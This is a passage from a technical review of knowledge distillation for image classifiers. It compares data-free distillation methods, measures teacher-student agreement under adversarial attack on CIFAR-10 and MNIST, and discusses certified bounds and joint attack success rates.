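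On CIFAR-10, one student trained only on generated images reached 83.69% accuracy. A student that learned from the same teacher with 200 real images per class reached 81.25%, and one trained on the full dataset without a teacher reached 91.04%. No perturbation budget kept the generated images close to real photographs, and most were fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Micaelli and Storkey then tested whether the teacher follows when an attack pushes the student across a decision boundary. They started from real test images that both models put in the same class and took $K = 100$ gradient steps on the student towards each other class $j$. At every step they compared the two models' probabilities for that class:

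$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,q_j(x^{k}) - p_j(x^{k})\,\big|$$

They averaged this over images and classes to get the *mean transition error*.

| Student | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on generated disagreements | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Distilled on real images | 0.64 | 0.68 |

In attacks on the student distilled on real images, the teacher's probability for the new class often did not rise with the student's, and for several images it stayed at zero throughout. This is close to what a differential attacker wants. The teacher's probability tracked the student's much more closely in attacks on the student trained on disagreements, which is some of the best evidence that this kind of training removes differences near real images. But the attack had no perturbation budget and used only the student's gradient. A search that also tried to keep the teacher's probability for the new class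 low could find differences that this attack missed.

The inputs that cause the largest disagreement are not always useful training examples. Without a limit on how far its images can differ from real ones, a generator can find images unlike anything the student will ever receive, for which the teacher's training did not determine an answer. Matching the teacher on these images uses up some of a small network's capacity and may teach it nothing about real ones. Micaelli and Storkey argue that this risk is limited in practice. Common networks assign most random noise to one or two classes, usually birds or frogs, so there are probably few decision boundaries far from real images where the student and teacher could disagree.

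Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, took the risk more seriously. They reward the divergence only while the teacher and student choose the same class:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_i p_i = \arg\max_i q_i\big]$$

The reward falls to zero as soon as the teacher's and student's labels differ, so the search favours images near a decision boundary. This excludes the images an attacker needs, which are those the two models label differently. Because generators tend to produce similar images, the method also rewards images that a second network can distinguish from those already made.

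With the same teacher and student architectures that Micaelli and Storkey used, the new method reached 90.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.74% for theirs. It also steers its images towards the statistics stored in the teacher's layers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the restriction on labels.

### Measuring agreement near an image

Lamb and colleagues also applied their test of agreement under attack to students trained to resist attacks. Their training method, *faithful distillation*, uses the same kind of search as AdaAD. The next table shows agreement with the teacher and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

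| Student's training | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Agreement, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Agreement, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 53% | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| ARD | 60% | 67% | 53% | 61% |
| RSLAD | 59% | 76% | 48% | 62% |
| Faithful distillation | 69% | 80% | 56% | 71% |

At a budget of 4/255, the ARD and RSLAD students were almost equally robust, but the RSLAD student agreed with its teacher nine points more often. A student's robust accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how closely it matches its teacher under attack.

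The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was probably only about 100 images, so nine points would be nine images. All the figures are whole percentages, and the same results put the teacher's accuracy on unaltered images at 72%, compared with 63.09% on the full test set. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, RSLAD agreed with its teacher 93.1% of the time at 8/255, compared with 90.3% for faithful distillation. An attack that followed gradients through both models, rather than only the student, might also find more disagreements.

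Lamb and colleagues also computed a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two models. They look for a number $\delta$ such that

$$\max_i\,|p_i(x') - q_i(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within the budget}$$

An upper bound $\delta$ on the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for any class can be computed by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, working out each logit's range, and converting these ranges into limits on the probabilities. The largest difference that PGD finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. If the teacher's top class always leads by more than $2\delta$, the student must choose the same class, because its probability for that class can be at most $\delta$ lower than the teacher's and its probability for any rival at most $\delta$ higher.

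| Faithfully distilled student | Average difference found by PGD | Average guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| MNIST, budget 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 4/255 | 0.187 | 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 0.245 | 0.864 |

At the smallest MNIST budget, a teacher's lead of about 0.11 is enough to guarantee agreement on a typical image. On CIFAR-10, the teacher would need a lead of about 0.95 at 4/255. At 8/255, the typical limit can't guarantee agreement because the required lead would exceed 1, the maximum possible. The networks were also very small, with only 20 units per layer in the MNIST student, and the method would be harder to apply to a ResNet.

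### What robust accuracy leaves open

None of these papers reports a joint success rate, meaning the share of images for which an attack finds an input that fools the student but not the teacher. Their robust accuracies put only wide limits on it. AutoAttack made the best AdvFunMatch student fail on 41.7% of test images and its teacher on 32.7%. The joint rate is therefore at least 9%, because even if those failures overlap as much as possible, the student fails on 9% of images where the teacher withstands every attack in the set. The rate could be as high as 41.7% if a differential attack can find an input that fools only the student for every image on which the student fails. For CGARD's student and teacher, the same calculation gives a range from about 2% to 48%.

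These limits assume that AutoAttack finds every possible failure, and they include images that the student misclassifies without any attack. They are still wide enough that an attacker could find it easier to make a student with better robust accuracy disagree with its teacher.

DIVA's low success on a quantised copy of an adversarially trained network gives some reason to expect a rate near the lower end, but that student was a close copy of its teacher, whereas the students here have different architectures and far fewer weights. Training against the KL divergence may also protect them less well against DIVA, whose loss depends only on the correct class. A direct test would be to run DIVA on an AdaAD or AdvFunMatch student and its teacher, and on an RSLAD student of the same teacher, with the same budget for both.
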